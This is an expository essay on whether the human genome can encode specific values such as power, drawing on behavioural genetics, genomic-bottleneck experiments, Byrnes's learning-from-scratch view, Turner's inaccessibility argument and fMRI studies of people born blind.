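# Can the human genome encode specific values? Development, learning and the evidence of behavioural genetics

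## What it would mean for genes to encode a value

Whether the human genome encodes specific values is a question in evolutionary psychology, neuroscience and behavioural genetics. The genome, all the DNA a person inherits, might give rise to particular goals, such as power or the welfare of others, or only to simpler machinery through which people learn their goals. Psychologists have argued over this for decades. More recently, some artificial intelligence researchers have taken it up because they want to know how a learning system comes to hold values.

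Someone who wants power over others may want a chieftaincy, a seat on a board, or enough money to direct what other people do. These things vary from one society to the next, and a newborn has no notion of any of them, but the DNA sequence is present from conception. For the genome to produce the wish for power, something in that sequence must lead, through cells and their connections, to a brain that later recognises a position of power and finds it worth having. Development might build a circuit that responds to the idea of being in charge. It might instead build a circuit for something simpler, such as pleasure in seeing others give way, and a child might learn from there to want offices and titles. Or it might supply only hunger, a liking for comfort and a capacity to learn, and people might discover that power gets them fed and comfortable. Genes play a part in all three cases, so the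 fact that they are involved explains almost nothing about how the wish arises.

### Genes, drives and values

A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use as a template for making a molecule, usually a protein. Proteins affect how nerve cells grow, which other cells they connect to and how they respond to chemical signals. Most of the DNA sequence is the same in everyone. The places where people differ, often by a single chemical letter, are called genetic variants. Genes that everyone shares can build a feature of the brain, but genetic differences between people's brains come only from variants.

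A reward signal is a signal inside the brain that makes the preceding behaviour or thought more likely to recur. An innate drive is a motive triggered by a circuit that forms during development, without learning. Hunger is the standard example. Steven Byrnes, in *Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), lists what happens in an undernourished animal: the brain generates a sensation of hunger, begins to reward the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) for getting food, reduces fertility and growth, and dulls pain. These responses don't require the animal to know where food is found.

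A value is a fairly stable, abstract goal that guides a person's choices. Much of the genetic research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model of values. His *Basic Human Values* describes values as beliefs tied to emotion, which hold across situations and serve as standards for judging actions and people. Each person also ranks their values, so two people who both care about power and kindness may still live very differently if they rank the two in a different order.

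Byrnes uses debt to illustrate the difference between drives and goals. Wanting to get out of debt is an explicit goal that arises from innate drives interacting with learned content, since nobody is born with the concept of debt. He also warns against expecting innate circuits to correspond one-to-one with the English words for motives. There may well be an innate drive related to status, but it need not be the same as the value labelled "power" in a questionnaire.

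Values also appear later than drives. According to developmental work cited in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath, 2016), babies act on momentary needs, and children begin to organise their lives around chosen goals and values only in the primary-school years. A trait that appears late can still have a genetic cause. Byrnes, for example, attributes the rise in sex drive at puberty to development, not learning. But a ten-year-old who wants to be in charge is using concepts that a baby lacks.

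### Three claims that can come apart

"Genes encode a value" can mean any of the following:

- The genome builds the value into nearly everyone.
- Genetic differences between people explain some of the differences in how strongly they hold the value.
- A genetic difference can change this one value and leave a person's other motives nearly as they were.

Evidence for one of these is often mistaken for evidence for another. A motive can be genetic even if people don't differ genetically in it. In a thought experiment in *Evolutionary Psychology*, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) imagine ancestors whose neural circuits made dung smell sweet. They caught more diseases and left fewer children, and after enough generations only dung-avoiders remained. The aversion in that story is genetic, but genetic differences explain none of the variation in it, because selection has removed the alternatives. The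 logic holds even though real people may well differ genetically in how easily they feel disgust.

Genetic differences can also matter to a value that no genome contains. Byrnes gives a case in the discussion below Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022). Alice has innate rewards that happen to make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. As a sheltered child she never meets such ideas. As an adult she meets plenty of people and arguments, and the authoritarian ones strike home. Nothing in human DNA stands for authoritarianism, but part of the reason why Alice holds it and her neighbour doesn't is genetic. (Byrnes admits that he does not know what kind of reward would have this effect.)

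He also discusses his liking for chocolate. Genes that affect taste probably contribute to it, he says, but people like thousands of particular things and clearly do not have a gene for each. A variant that made sweetness more intense would help explain who likes chocolate, but it would also help explain who likes honey, cake and ripe fruit. Similarly, a variant that made people bolder might increase the wish for power along with the appetite for novelty and risk. Genetic differences would then explain some of the variation in the wish for power, even though no variant affected that wish alone.

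The reverse is also possible. A rare mutation could abolish one motive in a few people without affecting the rest of their character, yet account for almost none of the differences across the population because so few people carry it.

### Schwartz's ten values

Many studies of how genes affect values use Schwartz's measure of values. He derives ten basic values from three requirements he considers universal: people's biological needs, the demands of coordinating with others, and the survival and welfare of groups.

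| Value | Central goal | Place on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by showing competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
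| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people close to one | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Power and achievement both involve the esteem of others. The difference is that achievement concerns performing well, while power concerns holding a dominant position.

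The ten values form a circle. Neighbours on it express similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Power and achievement lie opposite benevolence and universalism, since someone pursuing personal success will often get in the way of people who need help. Schwartz reports evidence for this arrangement in samples from 67 nations. Local researchers in 18 countries also added items they thought the survey had missed, and the analysis found no eleventh value. People differ a great deal in how they rank the ten, but the pattern of conflicts hardly changes. Schwartz (2022) calls the clash between power and universalism near-universal.

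Schwartz's derivation of a universal structure of values does not require that structure to be genetic. People everywhere live in groups and have limited time, and an afternoon spent on one's own advancement cannot be spent helping a neighbour. The same conflicts could arise wherever people learn to live together, even without a neural circuit for any of the ten values.

How researchers score the values matters too. In the study by Kandler and colleagues, 805 German twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents read short portraits of people and rated how similar each person was to them, from 1 to 6. One portrait for power describes somebody who wants to be "in charge and tell others what to do". Power came last of the eight values. The children rated it about 2.4 on average, against about 4.8 for benevolence, while their mothers rated it 2.4 and their fathers 3.0. Some respondents may be reluctant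 to admit that they want power. Still, the ratings show that "built into everyone" needs clarifying, because everyone may recognise power as something a person could want even though few people rank it high.

The circle also bears on whether a genetic change could affect one value alone. If Schwartz is right, anything that correlates with power should correlate similarly with achievement, and the correlation should weaken and then turn negative towards the opposite side of the circle. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, treat the circle as a continuum and divide it into 19 values instead of ten. The borders between neighbouring values are then partly a matter of convenience, and it would be surprising if a genetic variant changed power but left achievement unchanged. Part of the opposition between values comes from the scoring method. Kandler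 and colleagues, following Schwartz's practice, subtracted each person's average rating from that person's scores, so a rise in one value must lower the scores of some others.

### The range of positions

The hardcoded-values view holds that the genome specifies circuits for particular high-level values, in addition to general learning machinery and simple drives. Evolutionary psychologists come closest to this view. They hold that the mind is a large collection of special-purpose mechanisms, each of which evolved because it solved a recurring problem that affected how many children our ancestors had. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, argue that such mechanisms must come with content, and they list kin, cheater, friend, enemy, leader "and perhaps thousands of others" as candidates for innate concepts. They cite Steven Pinker's *The Blank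 Slate* (2002) in support, and Miller, also an evolutionary psychologist, works in the same tradition. On their account, behaviour is not rigid, because the mechanisms take local conditions as input, and culture grows out of them. Having an innate concept of a leader also does not amount to having an innate wish to be one.

Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, estimates that more than 90 per cent of the brain learns from scratch. That part's large-scale wiring may be innate, but its content starts out locally random and becomes useful only with experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which make up most of the remainder, hold the innate drives and send reward signals to the learning part. A human brainstem might reward high social status, while a squirrel's rewards burying nuts. Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* traces every human desire, including the desire for justice,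 directly or indirectly to these rewards. Shard theory, the work of Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, is a related view that treats values as learned decision habits triggered by particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet up or tell a joke, and over time the person comes to value friendship.

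Byrnes disagrees with the shard theorists Pope and Turner about the innate reward circuitry. They call it crude, whereas he thinks it is intricate, though far simpler than the desires people build on it. He also complains that they say "values" where he would say "desires". A taste for one brand of chocolate is a desire in his sense, but it is very different from any of Schwartz's ten values. Part of the disagreement about whether genes encode values arises because some writers mean desires in Byrnes's sense and others mean values like Schwartz's.

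Strong social-learning accounts attribute values mainly to upbringing, culture, and rewards and penalties from other people. Kandler and colleagues note that researchers have often attributed the similarity of values within families to socialisation. Schwartz, who is not a blank-slate theorist, gives an example of how social learning could work: in a society with conventional gender stereotypes, a woman is likely to meet approval when she pursues benevolence and penalties when she pursues power. People usually come to care more about what they can attain and less about what they can't, but power and security are exceptions, because economic hardship makes people rank them higher. These findings show that values change with circumstances, but they don't rule out a genetic contribution, because, as Schwartz notes, people's values also help determine their circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides,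 who oppose the strongest form of the social-learning position, call it the Standard Social Science Model, though few of the people this label covers would state their own view so strongly.

In 2022, proponents of the evolutionary and learning accounts debated each other on the online forum LessWrong. Turner and Pope had argued that a genome cannot wire a circuit directly to a concept the brain has not yet learned, and had built shard theory with that limit in mind. Miller replied in October with evidence that values are heritable, meaning that some of the variation in values within a population is associated with genetic differences. Pope and Byrnes responded in the comments on his essay.

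Miller charged that shard theory is a relatively blank-slate account. The word "relatively" matters because nobody in this dispute thinks that the mind starts out wholly blank. Even David Hume, whom Cosmides and Tooby cite as a typical blank-slate philosopher, thought the mind had three principles for connecting ideas. Miller distinguishes accounts that leave little innate machinery in the brain from accounts that make no use of what a trait evolved to do, and he thinks the second description fits shard theory better. Pope was surprised by the label. He roughly guessed that genetics explains about half of the variance in any given trait, including values.

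## How much a genome can specify about a brain

One argument against the hardcoded-values view is that the genome is too small to hold a person's values. The numbers are easy to check, but they support a weaker conclusion than some people draw.

### Counting the bits

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the paired chemical letters that make up DNA. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, rounds this to 3 billion, while *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives 3.2 billion. Each position holds one of four letters, so specifying it takes two bits (the answers to two yes-or-no questions). The genome can therefore hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

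The neuroscientist Anthony Zador estimates that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with more than a thousand synapses, or connections, for a total of at least 100 trillion synapses. Listing them all would require identifying the target neuron of each one. Specifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 36.5 bits, and using the lower count of 86 billion neurons reduces this only to 36.3. At 36 bits each, 100 trillion synapses need 3.6 quadrillion bits. That is about 580,000 times what the genome can hold, even if none of its DNA were used to build the rest of the body. Zador describes the shortfall as "at least six orders of magnitude", or a millionfold, which is slightly more than his figures imply.

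The result doesn't depend much on the exact assumptions. If each neuron could connect only to its 10,000 nearest neighbours, identifying each target would take about 13 bits, and the full list of connections would still be about 200,000 times too long to fit in the genome.

The useful part of the genome is also smaller than 775 megabytes. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) point out that much of the human sequence takes part in some biochemical process without necessarily being strongly shaped by selection. Much of the sequence is to some degree random, so it probably contains far less information than the maximum its length allows. Length is a poor guide to content anyway, and Zador notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours.

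The genome of a small enough animal could list every connection between its neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table of which neurons connect to which takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

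### What the count rules out

A human genome can't contain a synapse-by-synapse list. In the LessWrong debate over Miller's essay, one commenter argued that most of the brain must learn from scratch because the genome has only about 3 billion base pairs. Another objected that a program of a few gigabytes can generate far more than a few gigabytes of meaningful data. The program's size limits the Kolmogorov complexity of its output, which is the length of the shortest program that would produce that output. A very short program can produce a very large structure. In Zador's example, the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours can specify the wiring of a grid of any size.

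Another weakness of the commenter's argument is that some of the detail that doesn't come from the genome comes from chance rather than learning. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) note that genetically identical animals turn out differently even when raised in nearly identical conditions. If a synapse could form on either of two neurons without affecting behaviour, neither genes nor experience has to determine which.

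Miller replied that nobody thinks the genome codes for every synapse, just as nobody thinks it gives the position of every cell in the heart. He said evolutionary psychologists claim only that the genome reliably builds certain mechanisms, which might take far less information. In the same discussion, Byrnes guessed that thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) might describe the innate reward circuitry, while everything an adult likes and wants might take millions or billions.

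At 50 characters a line, 5,000 lines come to 250 kilobytes, about 0.03 per cent of the genome's raw capacity. A million lines would take 50 megabytes and still fit, but a billion would not. These figures are only a rough guide, because DNA is not pseudocode, but they leave ample room for a detailed set of innate drives. They also don't rule out innate circuits for each of Schwartz's ten values, so a case against such circuits has to rest on how development would build them.

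### Rules instead of a blueprint

Mitchell and Cheney argue that the genome is unlike a blueprint, in which each part corresponds to a part of the finished building. A DNA sequence, they say, directly encodes only which molecules tend to stick to which. Besides the templates for proteins, DNA contains sites where particular proteins attach and turn a gene up or down. In the bacterium *E. coli*, for instance, the genes for digesting lactose switch on only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. The activity of most genes instead varies by degrees and with some randomness.

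Such switches let an embryo form a brain without a map of one. A signalling chemical spreads from one group of cells and becomes less concentrated with distance. Cells at different points along this gradient switch on different genes and become different types. Each type makes its own proteins, and these affect which genes are active in its descendants, so each stage of development produces the machinery for the next.

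Growing nerve fibres then follow molecules that attract or repel them, and markers on the surface of other cells help them find the right kind of partner. A rule such as "cells with marker A connect to cells with marker B" can wire millions of neurons because it applies to types of cell rather than individual cells. The same small module can recur throughout a region. Later, activity in the circuits can refine the wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues mention that simple use-dependent rules can produce columns of cells in the visual cortex, with each column tuned to lines at a particular angle.

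Physics also helps to shape tissue, through the way proteins fold, cells stick together and membranes stretch. DNA only has to set up conditions in which the usual processes lead to a workable animal, and doesn't have to encode the physical laws behind them.

Mitchell and Cheney call the genome a generative model of the organism. They compare it to an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to squeeze images of horses, say, into a short list of numbers and to expand such lists into new images of horses. The individual numbers needn't correspond to a leg or a mane, but together they yield a horse. In the analogy, evolution does the squeezing over many generations and each embryo does the expanding. (They don't claim that a genome literally is an autoencoder, and the embryo, unlike the computer program, has to build its own decoder along the way.)

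If they are right, a drive such as hunger doesn't need its own stretch of DNA, because many genes together make its circuit a likely outcome of development. A single genome can even support several sets of behaviour. In many species of ants and bees, the same DNA can produce either a worker or a queen, with different bodies and habits, depending on the conditions in which she grows up. So the indirect action of genes doesn't show that they can produce only vague or general motives.

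### Squeezing a skill through a small genome

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck. Whatever evolution has built into an animal's behaviour must pass through it as a compact set of wiring rules. He argues that a great deal does pass through. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives another example, newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. Zador regards humans as an outlier because we spend perhaps more time learning than any other animal, but he thinks our learning also starts from innate wiring.

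Wiring a grid is much easier than wiring the brain of an animal that can dig a particular burrow. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether compact rules could also produce networks with specific skills. They used two artificial neural networks. The larger one performed a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and the smaller one stood in for the genome. The smaller network took two binary labels, each identifying a neuron in the larger network, and output the strength of the connection between those neurons.

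The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They rebuilt the large network from the small one's output and started again, repeating the cycle 500 times for the digits. The aim was to find a genome G that minimised

J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where E₀ is the error of the newly built network before any training, H is the amount of information in the genome, and γ sets how heavily size counts against it. In practice, they chose a size and then made the error as small as they could.

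| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections is about 10 per cent accurate on either task. The digit network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and 1,973 were enough to rebuild a version that was 94 per cent accurate. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to chance, so their arrangement was essential. In the video game *BeamRider*, a network rebuilt from a genome about 3,500 times smaller played almost perfectly from the first round.

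Some of these skills were narrow. Networks built from the digit genome had no head start in recognising clothing, and learned slightly more slowly than networks that started with random connections. The photograph genome did help with recognising house numbers. Its early layers, which detect simple visual features, were useful for the new task, while its last two layers slowed learning. A small genome can evidently hold specific abilities as well as general ones, so the bottleneck does not prove that everything specific must be learned.

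The experiment is still far from biologically realistic. The largest compression was a few thousandfold, while a human brain would need several hundred thousandfold. This gap may be less serious than it looks, because the minimum size of the small network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons in the large one. The researchers also wrote the results of each round of training back into the genome, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, since what animals learn isn't written into the DNA they pass on. And the layout of the inputs was fixed from the start, so the small network never had to connect anything to a concept that would form only later, in an unpredictable place.

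Later work has varied the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version in which the genome gives a range of likely strengths for each connection instead of one fixed value, which better matches the noise in real development. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compares connections that came through a bottleneck with ones a network had learned directly. The connections that came through the bottleneck kept a simpler, more regular structure, no matter how recently the researchers had added the task.

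### How fast selection can add information

The genome can encode a drive only if natural selection has had time to produce it. This is a weak constraint on hunger or sexual desire, which humans share with other mammals. It is a stronger constraint on motives found only in humans, because our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about six million years ago.

Hledík and colleagues work out how quickly selection can add information. They compare the probabilities of different evolutionary outcomes with selection and without it. In the simplest case, selection determines the letters at n places in the DNA and leaves the rest random, which adds 2n bits. More generally, the information is

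D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ),

where ψ is the probability of an outcome with selection, φ is its probability without selection, and the sum runs over all outcomes. They prove that D can't rise by more than kN⟨C⟩ per generation. N is the population size, and ⟨C⟩ is the expected cost of selection, a measure in bits of how much fitness varies within the population. The factor k is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 in asexual reproduction.

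Earlier theorists had derived much stricter limits because they treated evolution as deterministic. In the extreme case, only carriers of a favoured variant reproduce, and the variant takes over in one generation. Selection then adds only about one bit per unit of the cost of selection, whereas weak selection can add up to N bits. Strong selection adds less per unit because much of its effect is to make a variant spread faster, which adds no information to the final sequence.

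A rough calculation shows how much this matters for humans. It assumes 240,000 generations (six million years at 25 years each), a population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.01 bits per generation. The ceiling is then 2 × 10,000 × 0.01, or 200 bits per generation, which comes to 48 million bits (6 megabytes) over the whole period. At one bit per unit of cost, the total would be only 2,400 bits (300 bytes), or six lines of Byrnes's pseudocode.

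Six megabytes would be plenty for a set of new drives, but the real figure must be lower, because the six megabytes also have to cover changes to the skeleton, the immune system and everything else, and selection must also keep removing harmful mutations. But a new human motive might need little new information if it adjusted an old one, for example by strengthening a drive for company that other primates already have. The limit therefore allows for some uniquely human motives, and it favours modified old circuits over elaborate new ones.

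Hledík and colleagues simulated a trait that depended on 1,000 places in the genome, at each of which the better variant raised fitness by 1 per cent. Very little selection was enough to maintain 88 bits in total, though only about 0.09 bits at each place. If human motives evolved in this way, any one of them would depend on a great many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect.

### What the environment supplies

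A mind can also develop reliably without genes supplying everything in it. In the LessWrong debate, Miller recalled an argument Cosmides and Tooby had made since the late 1980s that the genome need not encode what the environment reliably provides. Every child meets solid objects that fall when dropped, so genes needn't encode all of physics for the child to develop an intuitive grasp of it. Miller compared this to the lungs, which won't grow properly without air of roughly the usual composition and pressure, though he thought it would be peculiar to say that they learn their structure from the air.

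Even the most direct genetic effects depend on the environment. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* points out that the statement "this gene codes for this protein" assumes a normal environment with the right resources. Any statement that genes code for a motive must make the same assumption.

This reply further weakens the information count as an argument against universal values. A value could develop in nearly everyone even if much of its content came from outside the genome, provided every childhood supplied that content. For example, all children depend on adults who can overrule them, and a wish for power might grow out of that experience and a fairly simple drive. Byrnes or a shard theorist would expect this too, but they would call it learning. Miller resists the word because he thinks it discourages people from asking what a trait evolved to do. Apart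 from the word, the two sides disagree about how far genes prepare a child to draw one particular lesson from experiences everyone has.

Experiments that withhold a normal experience can help settle such questions in animals. Zador cites monkeys that grew up without seeing any faces and still preferred faces when they first saw them. Their genes had evidently prepared them to find faces interesting, although monkeys have to learn which face belongs to which individual. It would be unethical to raise children without other people to find out whether they would still want power.

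## Why a gene cannot simply point at a learned concept

A monkey that has never seen a face can still prefer faces, because a face reaches every monkey's brain in much the same way, as a pattern of light on the retina. But people recognise power through more than one sense, from signs such as a uniform, a signature or the hush when somebody enters a room, and they have to learn what each sign means. A circuit that forms before birth could reward the idea of having power only if development connected the circuit to an idea that doesn't exist yet.

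### Turner's argument

Alex Turner argued in July 2022 that development can't do this. His essay was one of several that led up to the main statement of shard theory that September, according to the chronology in *The heritability of human values*. The inaccessibility argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn concepts such as death, family and power during their lives, as part of a model of the world that probably sits in the cortex.
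2. The cortex probably starts out with random connections, so nothing in the DNA fixes which cells will come to carry a particular concept.
3. A hardwired detector for a concept would need a connection, laid down by development, to the cells that carry it.
4. Therefore the genome can't specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks of death, family or power.

Turner implies, but does not state, that a prepared connection is needed. To support the claim about location, he notes that even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. He accepts that genes help shape the whole adult brain, including its concepts, and denies only that they can supply a ready-made detector for a learned concept. Values must then come from simpler innate machinery, such as reward circuits, learning rules and the brain's large-scale layout.

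He lists eleven things that he thinks no innate circuit can detect. Five concern other people: thoughts of seeking power, of one's family or of cheating on a partner, the suspicion of a swindle, and the sense that somebody has higher status. Two trigger well-known biases: putting more money into a failing project, and choosing differently when someone rewords the same odds. The other four are more abstract: thinking about goals (and confusing means with ends), telling reality from fiction, considering tampering with one's own reward signals, and adjusting to a new picture of the world, as when somebody learns that animals are made of cells and still loves their dog.

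Sensory signals are different because they arrive at fixed places. Development lays down the route from the eye to the brain, so an innate circuit on that route could respond to the look of a baby's face and trigger a reward. Turner does not object to such circuits.

He was also interested in how one might give an artificial neural network a goal defined by a concept it has yet to learn, and he framed his conclusion with that problem in mind. At least one of these statements, he argued, must be true:

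- The genome gets round the problem, and AI developers could do the same.
- The genome gets round the problem in a way that AI developers can't copy.
- The genome can't directly address the great majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

Turner favoured the last of the three, but his confidence has changed a good deal.

| Date | Probability that the genome gets round the problem | Reason for the change |
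|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Under 4% | Original estimate |
| Later in 2022 | About 8% | A conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher |
| 29 August 2022 | 3% | Partly, arguments from the 1950s about animal behaviour |
| 21 October 2024 | 30% | A new method for training neural networks |

The original estimate was for a circuit that checks whether someone is thinking about other people, while the 8 per cent was for genetic access to "several interesting mental events". Turner still thought it highly implausible that the genome could access most of them.

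The arguments from the 1950s came from Daniel Lehrman, a critic of the ethologist Konrad Lorenz. Lorenz attributed the pecking of newly hatched chicks to innate forces. Lehrman pointed to research tracing it to movements that develop inside the egg, and objected that calling a behaviour innate does not explain how it develops. The objection is fair, but it's hard to see why it should make an innate detector less likely, since pecking appears very reliably in chicks however it develops.

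*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the method behind the rise to 30 per cent. Training normally adjusts connections throughout a neural network after each batch of examples. Gradient routing multiplies the signals that carry these adjustments by a number that depends on both the example and the place in the network. The number is usually 1, which lets the signal through, or 0, which blocks it. This lets researchers confine what the network learns from one kind of example to one region. If brains did something similar, thoughts about people might end up in an area that an innate circuit could find, though Turner says only that this seems possible.

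Gradient routing can sort examples only after somebody has labelled them. A brain would need an equivalent label during learning, and an innate circuit could provide one only for things it already detected, such as faces or voices. Routing might therefore help with the concept of a person, but it would help much less with the concept of power unless some simpler sign of power could serve as the label.

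### Learning from scratch

The claim that the cortex begins with random connections draws on an idea in Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026). By his definition, a region that learns from scratch initially helps the animal no more often than chance. Byrnes compares the cortex to a memory system, which is valuable but doesn't help an animal that has not yet stored any memories. He thinks the striatum, a set of structures beneath the cortex, and the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, also learn from scratch. The cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the human brain by volume and the cerebellum about 10 per cent.

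Such a region can still contain much innate structure. Genes may set the rules by which its connections change, how it turns inputs into outputs, its large-scale wiring, and how fast it learns at different ages. Byrnes says that a cortex with 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 places would still meet his definition.

The lessons don't have to come from the outside world either. In his hypothetical example, a bird's brainstem can tell a good song from a bad one but doesn't encode how to sing. The learning regions work that out by trial and error. Every bird of the species would then sing much the same song, and people would rightly call it innate, even though each bird had learned to produce it.

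The starting connections are random only at a small scale. Development can send signals from the eyes to one part of the cortex and signals from the ears to another. But Byrnes thinks that within a cluster of a few dozen tiny neurons called granule cells, each cell connects at random to some of the nearby inputs. These cells combine incoming signals in a great many ways, and other cells then learn which combinations are useful. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, more than half the neurons in the brain. Fruit fly brains contain a similar arrangement, and the connections differ even between genetically identical flies.

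If chance determines what a cell responds to, an innate circuit can't use that cell's signals without learning what they stand for. Genes could still influence what the cell is likely to respond to. Pope points out that programmers choose among several random distributions when they set the starting connections of an artificial network, and he expects genes to affect the local pattern of connections in much the same way.

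Byrnes's evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, but takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. If they are right, other parts of the brain must produce a newborn's useful behaviour. But experiments on babies are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns who stick out their tongues are copying an adult or reacting to anything interesting, including flashing lights. And by three months, a baby has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

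Byrnes also argues from the similarity of cortical tissue across areas that handle vision, language and planning. One general learning procedure, given different inputs in each area, would explain how similar tissue does such different jobs. Neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is. Byrnes's main reason for believing the hypothesis is that it has helped him explain many other facts about the brain, but this is difficult for anyone else to weigh.

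One commenter on his post raised the more specific objection that cells in an animal's visual cortex still respond to lines at particular angles when experimenters sew its eyelids shut so that it never sees. Byrnes asked whether this was true even without retinal waves, the bursts of spontaneous activity that sweep across the retina before an animal can see. The commenter answered that blocking the waves badly disrupts the cortex, and that mice with abnormal waves fail to follow moving stripes. The cells are thus tuned before any visual experience, but the tuning depends on activity in the eye. This illustrates Byrnes's distinction between learning and learning from the environment, since the cortex learns from activity that the retina generates.

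The same commenter doubted that the cortex has a starting point, because cells are still migrating, connecting and dying while early activity refines the circuits. The argument from local randomness also depends on a layer of granule cells, which Byrnes concedes is found in many cortical areas but not all.

Evidence about the cortex's large-scale layout is easier to reconcile with his view. The Transmitter's *Cortical territories compete in developmental space race* reports that Nenad Sestan of Yale University and his colleagues found two competing genetic programmes in cortical tissue from human and macaque fetuses. One promotes association cortex, the areas that do more than process a single sense. Genes evidently help divide the cortex into territories before birth, but this division doesn't determine what any particular cell will represent.

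Neuroscientists have no settled view. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone welcomes Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers it. Marblestone proposed in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. Byrnes expects Cosmides, Tooby, Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists to disagree with him about the cortex. He thinks most neuroscientists have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

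Turner's conclusion could hold even if Byrnes were wrong. Turner says in a footnote that learning from scratch would be enough to make values inaccessible, but isn't necessary. Even if genes wired every cell that responds to edges, colours and simple shapes, development would still have no fixed place to connect a circuit for power, a concept that a child puts together years later.

### Predictable places and the evidence from blindness

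Concepts could end up in predictable places even if the brain's starting connections are random. Signals from the eyes always enter the cortex in the same area, and cells that respond to shapes might always form a certain distance from it, with those that respond to people a little farther on. One commenter on Turner's essay suggested that innate circuits could use the fixed locations of simple sensations as reference points and find everything else by its usual distance from them.

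Turner had anticipated this idea and thought people born blind were a decisive counterexample. He wrote that their brains develop dramatically different functional areas, so their concept of a person should form somewhere else, and an innate circuit wired to the usual place would miss it. Yet blind people care about others. He concluded that either the circuit isn't what makes people care about others, or it doesn't exist.

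The logic is sound if the concept really does move, but several experiments suggest that at least some of the relevant areas stay in place. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) examined a region on the underside of the brain where, in sighted people, separate areas respond to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Fourteen people born blind heard sounds associated with these categories, and 20 sighted people heard the sounds and also saw pictures. Activity patterns in the blind participants predicted which category a sighted person was looking at, and the layout of the region was very similar in the two groups.

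In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, Murty and colleagues scanned people born blind while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. They found strong responses to faces in the lateral fusiform gyrus, a fold of cortex where sighted people have an area for recognising faces. Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain* notes that this doesn't prove the preference is innate, because the participants had touched faces before. But the area's connections with the rest of the brain were similar in blind and sighted people, and these connections predicted where the responses to faces would occur. Inherited long-distance wiring might therefore determine where the area forms, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

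Infants provide some evidence for the same view. AZoLifeSciences' *Brain Research Offers Fresh Insights into the Nature Versus Nurture Debate* (2025) describes a study of this part of the brain, which found that key features of its organisation exist from birth but that it can also change considerably with experience.

Other findings support Turner. *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent* (Saccone, Tian and Bedny, 2024) reviews evidence that parts of the visual cortex in blind people respond to the grammar of sentences, a drastic change of function. It also discusses the shared preferences for categories such as faces, and concludes that young cortex can take on many different functions.

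Early vision matters too. In *Visual and auditory object representations in ventral visual cortex after restoring sight*, Rączy, Linke and colleagues (2025) studied people who were born with cataracts and later had them removed. Their brains' selective response to faces was much weaker than in people with normal sight, but their response to scenes was indistinguishable from normal. Any inherited layout evidently isn't enough to give the face area its normal visual function.

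So Turner's description fits some of the visual cortex, but it seems wrong about the areas most closely involved in recognising people. The evidence from blindness does not rule out an innate circuit that reads signals from the face area, but such a circuit would be crude. Both a grandmother's face and a rival's activate the area, and telling them apart would require reading a finer pattern that depends on whom the person has met. The experiments also tested faces, bodies, scenes and objects, so they provide no evidence that thoughts of power or death, the concepts the hardcoded-values view needs, have a fixed place in the brain.

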